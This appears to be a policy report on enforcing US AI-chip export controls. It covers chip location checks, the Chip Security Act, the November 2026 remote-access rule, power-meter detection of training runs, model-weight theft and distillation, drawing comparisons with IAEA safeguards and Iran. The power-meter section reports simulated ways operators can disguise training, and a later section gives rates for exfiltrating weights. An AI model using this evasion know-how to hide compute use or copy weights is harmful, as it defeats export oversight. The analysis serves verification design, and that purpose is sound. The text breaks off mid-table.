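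Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It is free and open source, and it monitors the health and identity of a customer's chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from data sent by the servers and from communication delay. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, though the two counts may include different models.

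Nvidia's location verification tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool of "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News's *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered chips, and did not explain what would happen to operators who decline. They may be unable to become official partners, since the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify.

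Nvidia supports signed identity checks only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That leaves out the H200, which BIS may license for China. The H100 trial suggests that the H200 lacks only software support, which Nvidia could add.

Estimates of accuracy vary. Voltgrid News cites a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, while the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, gives about 50 miles (80 km). A 32 km radius corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond, so only a server in the same area could locate a chip that precisely. Both figures probably describe what is possible in a city with good server coverage.

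The larger weakness is in the reporting. The operator holds the location data, and BIS sees it in audits. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get it at other times. If BIS audited an operator once a year, officials could be unaware of a diversion for a year, even if the software checked locations daily. To meet the deadlines in the table, Nvidia or the operator would have to tell BIS within days about every chip that goes silent without explanation.

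### Cameras and seals

Video inspection can cover some of what delay checks miss. An auditor watching a live tour can read serial numbers, see chips that are switched off, and tell neighboring buildings apart. Avellar and Grunewald rate it less effective than delay checks, mainly because an operator could fake the video. They suggest running delay checks continuously, adding a video tour when a group of chips stops responding, and visiting in person if the tour leaves doubt.

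Avellar and Grunewald take the IAEA's Next-Generation Surveillance System as their model for fixed cameras. Its cameras sit in housings that show whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors can combine such cameras with laser scanners that form a virtual fence around guarded items, so a forger would have to deceive several independent instruments at once. IAEA-grade cameras are not on sale, but Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial camera that seems suitable.

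Nuclear inspectors also put seals on containers. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container since the last measurement, so inspectors need not measure the contents again on every visit. Electronic seals record the time of each opening, and some can send that record to the agency. A regular reply from a chip does a similar job between physical counts. The reply has one advantage over a seal, because a thief who empties a container leaves its seal behind, while a stolen chip still carries its key.

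The IAEA has more control over its instruments, however, because it owns the seals and cameras, installs them and checks them for tampering. A chip belongs to the buyer, and the software and servers that check its location belong to Nvidia, which earns money from the sale. An independent body could run some of the landmark servers, which would at least remove the need to trust Nvidia's timings.

State consent also makes the IAEA's data easier to interpret. Under their safeguards agreements, governments accept the agency's instruments, and those with an Additional Protocol must also let it transmit the data automatically. When Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, the agency knew which coverage it had lost, and other members could see that Iran had withdrawn cooperation.

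A location check on an exported chip needs only the buyer's agreement, which the seller can make a condition of the sale. That is quicker to arrange than a treaty, but the host government can still interfere. If Beijing forbade Chinese data centres to answer American servers, every licensed chip in China would stop replying, and a missing reply would no longer distinguish a stolen chip from one in its declared rack. BIS could respond only by refusing to license the next batch.

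### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan House group led by Bill Huizenga followed six days later. The original version covered chips under entry 3A090 and its companion entry for computers, 4A090. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

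The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training but quotes the main clauses in full, compared the two texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
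|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | within 180 days of enactment | within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | within 180 days | within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | mandatory if judged appropriate | optional, up to two years after the study |

If Congress passed the March text in December 2026, the basic mechanism could arrive as late as December 2027. By then, better algorithms may have cut the number of chips it takes to cause concern to a third of today's. Any stronger mechanism might not arrive until the end of 2030.

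The March text also lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, with delay-based checks and "periodic on-site audits" among the options. The CAIS Action Fund presents this choice as a strength, because audits suit data centres not connected to the internet. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator would have time to prepare. The objection is sound, because an annual audit announced weeks ahead would satisfy the wording yet miss every deadline derived earlier. The law's effect would depend mostly on the rules BIS writes under it.

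The reporting duty may matter more than the choice of mechanism. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The law would therefore require them to report chips that stop responding, which Nvidia's present arrangement does not. But the duty depends on which country a chip is in, so a resale within Malaysia might not trigger it.

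The requirement applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the rule takes effect, so on a plain reading it would probably not cover chips already installed abroad. It would probably also miss chips sold to a supposed American customer and then smuggled out, as in Operation Gatekeeper, unless manufacturers put the same software on every chip. The bill allows the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and user but does not require it to.

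By July 2026, lawmakers had moved to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's lobbying had helped remove a different chip measure from the previous year's defence bill. Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that the revelations about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent made tighter laws more likely this time (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026).

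On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The final text was not yet public on 4 December, but Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the Commerce Department will still be able to choose the method.

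### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's decision to require foreign cloud companies to use its own tool supports his account. The association is partly right that the requirements are untested, since nobody has run such a system at scale against owners determined to cheat it.

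China's objection is about trust. In July 2025 its internet regulator, citing American calls for tracking features, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied it and adopted the line "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A year later, when US lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

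Supporters reply that a location check gives nobody access to the data on a chip, and that the bill rules out the features people fear. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which the bill requires no mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is a good answer about the bill, but it is less reassuring to a Chinese buyer, who has to trust that later software updates will not add such a feature. The worry has some basis, since IAPS itself suggests that regulators could one day pair location checks with a lock that disables chips in the wrong region.

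Some critics compare the proposal with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan to build government access into encryption devices. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a delay check would not reveal the chip's exact position or anything about the customer's work. That is true of the signal alone, but Nvidia's software collects more, including data on the condition of each machine. A customer worried about privacy therefore has reason to ask for only the location check.

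Cost is the weakest objection to verifying chip location remotely. IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even at the top of that range, a year of servers costs about as much as 400 H100s.

Lost sales are harder to assess. The chip industry fears that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers that do not track their products, such as Huawei. But three security companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, predicted faster approvals and larger contracts in a letter to congressional leaders. They acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which summarises an NBC report.

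The buyers' choices will depend on what they get in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licence rules burdened honest customers, and that the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if promising to use it helped those customers get approval. BIS could encourage adoption by offering faster licence decisions to buyers whose chips respond regularly.

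## Diversion without moving a chip: remote access and copied model weights

Suppose that all 10,000 chips a Malaysian data centre has declared are in their racks and pass every location check. The owner could still be renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company whose engineers log in from Shanghai. An employee could also have copied the weights of a model trained there and left with the file. In both cases the chip inventory would still match the declaration. On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted such remote rentals and, in the same rule, abolished its export category for model weights.

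### Why renting chips was not an export

BIS decided in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its export rules. An export meant sending a chip or software across a border, and a customer who only logs in receives neither. A Chinese company that could not import 1,000 H100s could therefore rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, concludes that until November 2026 American controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

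BIS could still restrict some remote access despite its own reading. It could forbid remote access as a condition of a chip licence, as it does for H200s. Avellar and Grunewald add that Americans who help train a model may also need a licence if they know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in an arms-embargoed country. The House of Representatives passed a bill, described in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, that would give BIS direct authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. Without waiting for the bill to become law, the administration issued a new rule that still regulates the movement of chips but makes the licence depend on who will use them remotely.

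### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS issued it but said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

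The central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence when three conditions hold together:

1. Someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a country an advanced AI chip or a server containing one.
2. That person knows that it is going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give computing power directly or indirectly to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
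3. The computing power supplied to such companies exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, or 758 H100s, at one data centre or across linked ones.

"Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape liability by avoiding questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. It says it wants to keep these companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

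Linked data centres are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but it also shows how a customer could gain more computing power without a licence. If ten unconnected sites each rented out 700 H100s to Chinese companies, none would reach the limit, but together they would supply 7,000, or seven significant quantities at the value proposed here. If one customer then used all ten sites for a single training run, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but an operator who saw only its own site might not know that the others were involved.

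The control continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence. The rule also removes the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so an American chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign server.

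Data centres that were already supplying more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Chips on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a separate 30-day allowance.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat. The exemption makes verification harder, since an operator can claim it for chips that a customer uses to train a language model. An inspector would have to find out what software is running, and could not learn this from the chip's serial number or location.

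The second part of the rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales to American-owned buyers there need reports instead of a licence, and Stan says exporters must file them monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it, lower its standing under the export rules or put the people involved on the Entity List.

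The monthly reports could matter a good deal for timeliness, because the deadline for detecting 1,000 diverted chips is three months and inventories from approved data centres arrive only every six months. But the reports cover sales to American-owned buyers, who are probably less risky.

Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to use foreign factories and packaging companies for advanced chips. The rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, keeps the provision that extends American control to many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, BIS would have much less power over servers that never pass through the United States.

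### The dispute over past deployments

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for sales to companies with a Chinese parent. Data centre operators may see it as a reversal, because they built businesses on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes significant but contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave companies headquartered in China remote access. Wiley's reading of the older opinions supports the operators, at least where they bought the chips for themselves and sold only computing time.

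The May 2026 guidance concerned a different transaction, the sale of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS considered the licence requirement for these sales still in force because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and so was unaffected by the decision not to enforce that rule. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep running chips they had bought without a licence, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS did not define the term.

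The argument over past conduct affects how much BIS will learn now. An operator that was already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has to disclose this if it applies by 17 February. If it fears that BIS will use the application as evidence of an old violation, it has a reason to drop the customer quietly or hide the arrangement. A clear promise not to penalise operators for earlier rentals they honestly declare would probably be worth more to BIS than the few old cases it might win, though it would reward companies that ignored the spirit of the controls.

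### Identifying the customer

The rule makes sellers responsible for the first check. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to examine their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before the rule appeared, describe a thorough check in which the seller would collect the customer's registration number, owners and their shareholdings, directors, intended use and place of work, then compare them with the government's restricted-party lists. Commercial databases can trace ownership through layers of companies, but a well-disguised front company will get through if the database is out of date.

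Exporters' present checks mostly consist of collecting documents. Avellar and Grunewald would require the fuller version in high-risk cases and have accredited auditors confirm that the seller did it. They would also compare a customer's business with its declared use of computing power, so that a small biology laboratory renting thousands of chips would attract questions. They rate these methods as follows:

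| Method | In use today? | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller customer checks | yes | medium | low |
| Audits of those checks | something similar | medium | low |
| Comparing business with declared use | something similar | low | low |
| Audits of computing power supplied | no | medium | moderate |

A check made when the customer signs up soon loses its value, because the customer can change owners or let someone else use the account. Avellar and Grunewald accept that fuller checks can screen customers before a sale but cannot monitor them continuously. When access to computing power begins the same day, that screening is the only check that could come in time to stop someone from running an existing model.

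### Auditing the computing power sold

In a compute provisioning audit, an auditor uses the cloud company's bills, usage data and records of which chips it assigned to whom to work out how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald propose measuring the total number of operations, but the November rule limits peak speed. An auditor enforcing the rule would therefore find the highest combined TPP of the chips assigned to Chinese companies at any one moment. Both measures are useful, because a company that stays just under 758 H100s never exceeds the rule's limit, however many operations it accumulates.

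The auditor can also borrow the idea of a balance from nuclear accounting, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 21.6 |
| Rented to named customers | 16.4 |
| Operator's own work | 1.2 |
| Repairs and tests | 0.6 |
| Idle, according to the logs | 3.4 |

The entries add up, but the operator could have listed as idle the 2.16 million chip-hours that a barred customer would use by running 1,000 chips all quarter. About 1,570 chips would then be listed as idle at any moment, though 1,000 of them were in use. If the auditor could measure the power drawn by individual chips without warning, testing three of the chips listed as idle, chosen at random, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one in use.

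An operator can hide diverted use more effectively by listing the hours under a front company. The totals then balance and the chips appear as busy as expected, so the audit is only as reliable as the checks on the operator's customers. Auditors also have less independent evidence about how chips are used than about which chips are in stock, because serial numbers come from the manufacturer but the operator writes its own usage logs.

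Customers can also spread their work across cloud companies, and no single company can see rentals from its competitors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The rule does not appear to create such an exchange. Companies might refuse to reveal their customers to rivals, so BIS or an independent body would probably have to hold the data.

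Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the worst uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusual amounts of computing power. A customer could run dozens of copies of a large model without exceeding a limit of 758 H100s, and audits of customers above the limit would not detect them.

### Detecting training from the power supply

A meter on the building's power supply could provide evidence of use that does not rely on the operator's records. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea with simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

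In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests have no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The rhythm drifts, however, since the whole run waits for its slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat. A test that looks for one fixed frequency loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method for following a wandering tone, which engineers developed for sonar and astronomers use to search for gravitational waves. It takes five minutes of readings, divides them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures how much the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A program then searches for the path through these frames with the highest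 score:

score = (1/36) × [sum of ln(strength at the chosen frequency ÷ median strength) − total steps moved]

One step is a change of 1/16 Hz between consecutive frames. A strong tone that drifts slowly gets a high score, and random noise does not, because following it takes too many steps. The method flags a window when its score is above a threshold that only 1% of windows without a large training run would exceed.

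The test caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no effort to hide them. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The only equipment needed is a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. An ordinary billing meter would be far too slow.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings, and still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. Inserting random pauses did little to help the operator and wasted much of the chips' time. Varying the amount of work in each cycle was the best disguise. It wastes no chip time, but it makes learning less efficient because the model gets too much data before some updates and too little before others.

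The comparison below covers the two strongest versions, each tested on 200 simulated runs monitored for a day. The method combined evidence from successive windows, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% for the whole run.

| Disguise | Five-minute windows missed | Runs flagged in an hour | In six hours | In a day | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied work with a few very long cycles | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
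| Varied work around a constant average | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The second version escaped detection in 13% of runs. Nearly all of these would have escaped even with longer monitoring, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up over time. However, the operator cannot count on escaping, because that depends on the rhythm of the run. The operator also still has to pay for the extra computing.

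The extra computing changes the deadline for detection. With 93% more computing, a run of 10²⁵ operations on 1,000 H100s would take 21 months instead of 11, well past the point where a developer would do better to wait for improved algorithms. An operator could instead use almost twice as many chips, but that would make the customer easier to find in other ways. Kimpson and colleagues found that careful tuning cut the extra computing to 81%, which would not change the conclusion much.

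### From a simulation to a real data centre

The flagging rates are predictions, because Kimpson and colleagues generated all the power readings from a model and took no measurements in a data centre. Their model of power use during training draws on published measurements, but they built the one for inference themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. They measured the learning penalty by training a language model with 30 million weights on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. A model with a trillion weights is tens of thousands of times larger, and the penalty could be larger or smaller at that scale.

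Some evidence comes from real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a fast probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Four ways of evading it reduced the chip's output by 28 to 69%. The probe took about a million times as many readings per second as a building's meter would. With a meter at the edge of the site, inspectors would have to pick out the same pattern of power use among many jobs, after power supplies and cables have smoothed it.

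The next step would be to measure a data centre whose owner cooperates. Even a good result would not amount to field verification, because a cooperating owner runs the workloads that researchers request and lets them calibrate the meter. An owner trying to hide training could install batteries that charge and discharge in time with the training cycle, so that the meter records a flat load. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the power grid. Inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips, but only if they know the batteries exist and can get inside the building.

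The method can also raise false alarms. It detects a regular rhythm, which some lawful work has, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, and which the chips' power-control circuits can also produce. A data centre that trains models for lawful customers would set off the alarm constantly, and inspectors could not tell from the meter whose training it was.

The meter would work best at a site licensed for a narrow range of uses. For instance, BIS could license a data centre in Malaysia to run finished models for Chinese customers on condition that nobody trains models there. Any steady rhythm in the meter's readings would then need explaining, and a warning within a day would easily meet a three-month deadline. At a cloud company with hundreds of customers running all kinds of work, a meter could only support the audit.

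### How quickly someone can copy a model

Copying the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit a second and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. An employee with physical access could also carry the copy out on a small drive. The owner still has the original and every chip is still in its rack, so a recount of the chips would not reveal the copying.

In nuclear safeguards terms, one complete copy of a model's weights is a significant quantity, and the conversion time is a few hours if the thief already has two servers. No programme of inspection visits could detect a theft that quickly. The owner has to detect it on its own network, where staff can monitor who opens the file and how much data leaves the building.

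A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights. Suppose a data centre sends its users 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, which is 40 gigabytes at about four bytes each. If the owner capped all outgoing traffic at 50 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all of the remaining 10 gigabytes would need 100 days to remove 1,000 gigabytes of weights, or 50 days if the thief first compressed them to half their size. Security staff would have weeks to notice the steady excess. This resembles protracted diversion from a plutonium plant, but data is easier to measure than plutonium in a pipe. The cap works only if it covers every route out of the building, including those that administrators use for repairs.

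Under the H200 rule, a cloud provider in China must promise not to give weights trained on the chips to unnamed users. BIS has no obvious way to check the promise. The provider's logs would show a transfer only if the provider kept them honestly, and the recipient could be on the same premises.

### The rise and removal of category 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the first American export control on model weights on 15 January 2025. The new category, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of advanced models. According to Perkins Coie, it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for exports to any country. BIS used the amount of training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability.

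Open models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. To keep companies from avoiding the control by starting with an open model, BIS also covered private versions that had received enough additional training. That training had to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the model's total, whichever was higher. For a model with a total of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold was 5 × 10²⁵. Even 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would take 1,000 H100s more than two years.

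Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The category stayed in the regulations for 22 months until the November 2026 rule removed it.

The loss of 4E091 matters less for detection than it might seem. Thieves would not have applied for a licence, and the category gave BIS no way to discover that a copy existed. Its threshold would also have become outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations that a given capability requires. But the category could have given BIS a useful record of the foreign data centres to which American companies had lawfully sent their weights, so officials who suspected a leak would have known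 which sites to examine first. A reporting duty could provide the same record without a worldwide licence requirement.

### Theft of weights and imitation through outputs

Some leaks have come from people who received a model legitimately. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and they appeared on a file-sharing network about a week later. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. In each case the public learned of the copy because someone posted it, whereas a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

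Even a company with Google's resources can miss an insider stealing AI secrets for more than a year. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Department of Justice said that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. Prosecutors said Ding disguised the copying by pasting material into a notes application on a company laptop and converting it to PDF files before uploading it. In December 2023 Ding, still an employee, downloaded the files to a personal computer. Model weights, which were not part of this case, are much larger than 2,000 pages of text, so monitoring network traffic should expose their theft more easily.

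A competitor can also imitate a model without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer sends millions of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to get around its access restrictions.

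Both American companies compete with the firms they accused, and Anthropic has long argued for strict chip controls, so their interpretation warrants some caution. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the imitators gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be far too few to reproduce a model's general abilities, but they could help with a narrow task such as grading another model's answers.

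Counting chips would not detect distillation, because it takes so little computing. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so a model using 100 billion weights at a time would need about 10²² operations to train on those tokens once, which a single H100 could do in a year. The evidence is in the seller's account records, which can allow quick detection. Anthropic said it noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But one intermediary network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. A cloud company trying to identify the real users of its chips would face the same kind of deception.

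### Weapon designs as a comparison

Nuclear accounting has never covered information either. A bomb design has no mass to record in a material balance, and a state can copy one without disturbing any seal. In January 2004, Libya surrendered a warhead design it had obtained from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Swiss investigators later found more advanced designs on network members' computers. Inspectors could secure the copies they found but could not prove that no others existed.

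The IAEA can tolerate this gap because a weapon design is useless without plutonium or high-enriched uranium, which inspectors track. Model weights are similarly useless without chips to run them. Tracking chips does little to prevent small-scale use, since 16 H100s can run a trillion-weight model and nobody could track every group of 16. An accurate chip ledger would do more to limit a government that wants to use a stolen model across its army or economy, because a thousand H100s can hold only about 60 copies of a model that size, and serving millions of users takes a large stock of chips.

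## What happens after a diversion is found

Discovering that 1,000 chips are missing is useful only if someone can then stop them from being used. Detection is timely when it leaves enough time to do that, so the speed of the response matters as much as the frequency of inspections. To end the benefits of a diversion, someone has to suspect it, someone has to confirm it, an authority has to decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect. More frequent inspections mainly shorten the time before someone suspects a diversion.

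### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022) explains that the Board does not need proof of diversion and may report a state if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". But the Board can't treat an unexplained loss as a diversion without further inquiry. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, and the agency should first investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

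By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for noncompliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes how politics slowed the first Iranian case. Evidence of secret sites emerged in 2002, but the Director General left the finding of noncompliance to the Board, whose members hoped for a negotiated settlement. The Board did not make the finding until the end of 2005, though the noncompliance had been obvious for over three years. In 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished secret reactor in Syria instead of reporting it, partly because it did not trust the IAEA and the Security Council to act.

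### Iran as the test case

The second Iranian case has taken longer. The IAEA opened its current investigation of undeclared material and sites in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*) and gave the Board a full assessment on 31 May 2025. The assessment contained clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations but none of a current illicit programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

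The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July.

Until the strikes, the IAEA knew Iran's declared stock in detail. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency has since lost continuity of knowledge, its term for an unbroken record of counts, seals and cameras showing that previously measured material is still there. Its timeliness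 goal for such material is one month, but by December 2026 it had not checked the stock for nearly 18 months.

Satellite images could still raise suspicion. By early February 2026 they had shown the IAEA regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access on 6 February, and Iran refused the same day. Three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked again.

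In June 2026, Washington and Tehran reached a preliminary agreement to end the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites, and on 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

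The IAEA's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council will probably have little effect. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out that Russia and China voted against it and can veto any measure in the Council. After the 2006 referral, by contrast, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses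 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Military force was the only response that took effect within days, but it also damaged verification. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calls the June 2025 strikes a major blow to Iran's programme and to the system for verifying it. The strikes wrecked most of the enrichment plants, but the IAEA can no longer say where the enriched uranium is.

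Brundage draws a lesson for AI from Iran, where hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings, yet those findings did not prevent a war. The dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and a decision is much harder to inspect than an enrichment plant. Officials who find 1,000 chips in the wrong building will have a similar problem, because the chips' location does not show what their new owner intends to do with them.

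### How long each stage takes

The table compares Iran with chips. The last column is an estimate that assumes chips respond to location checks every day and BIS can order an owner to send in a chip within 48 hours.

| Stage | Iran, second case | Chips now | Chips with daily location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
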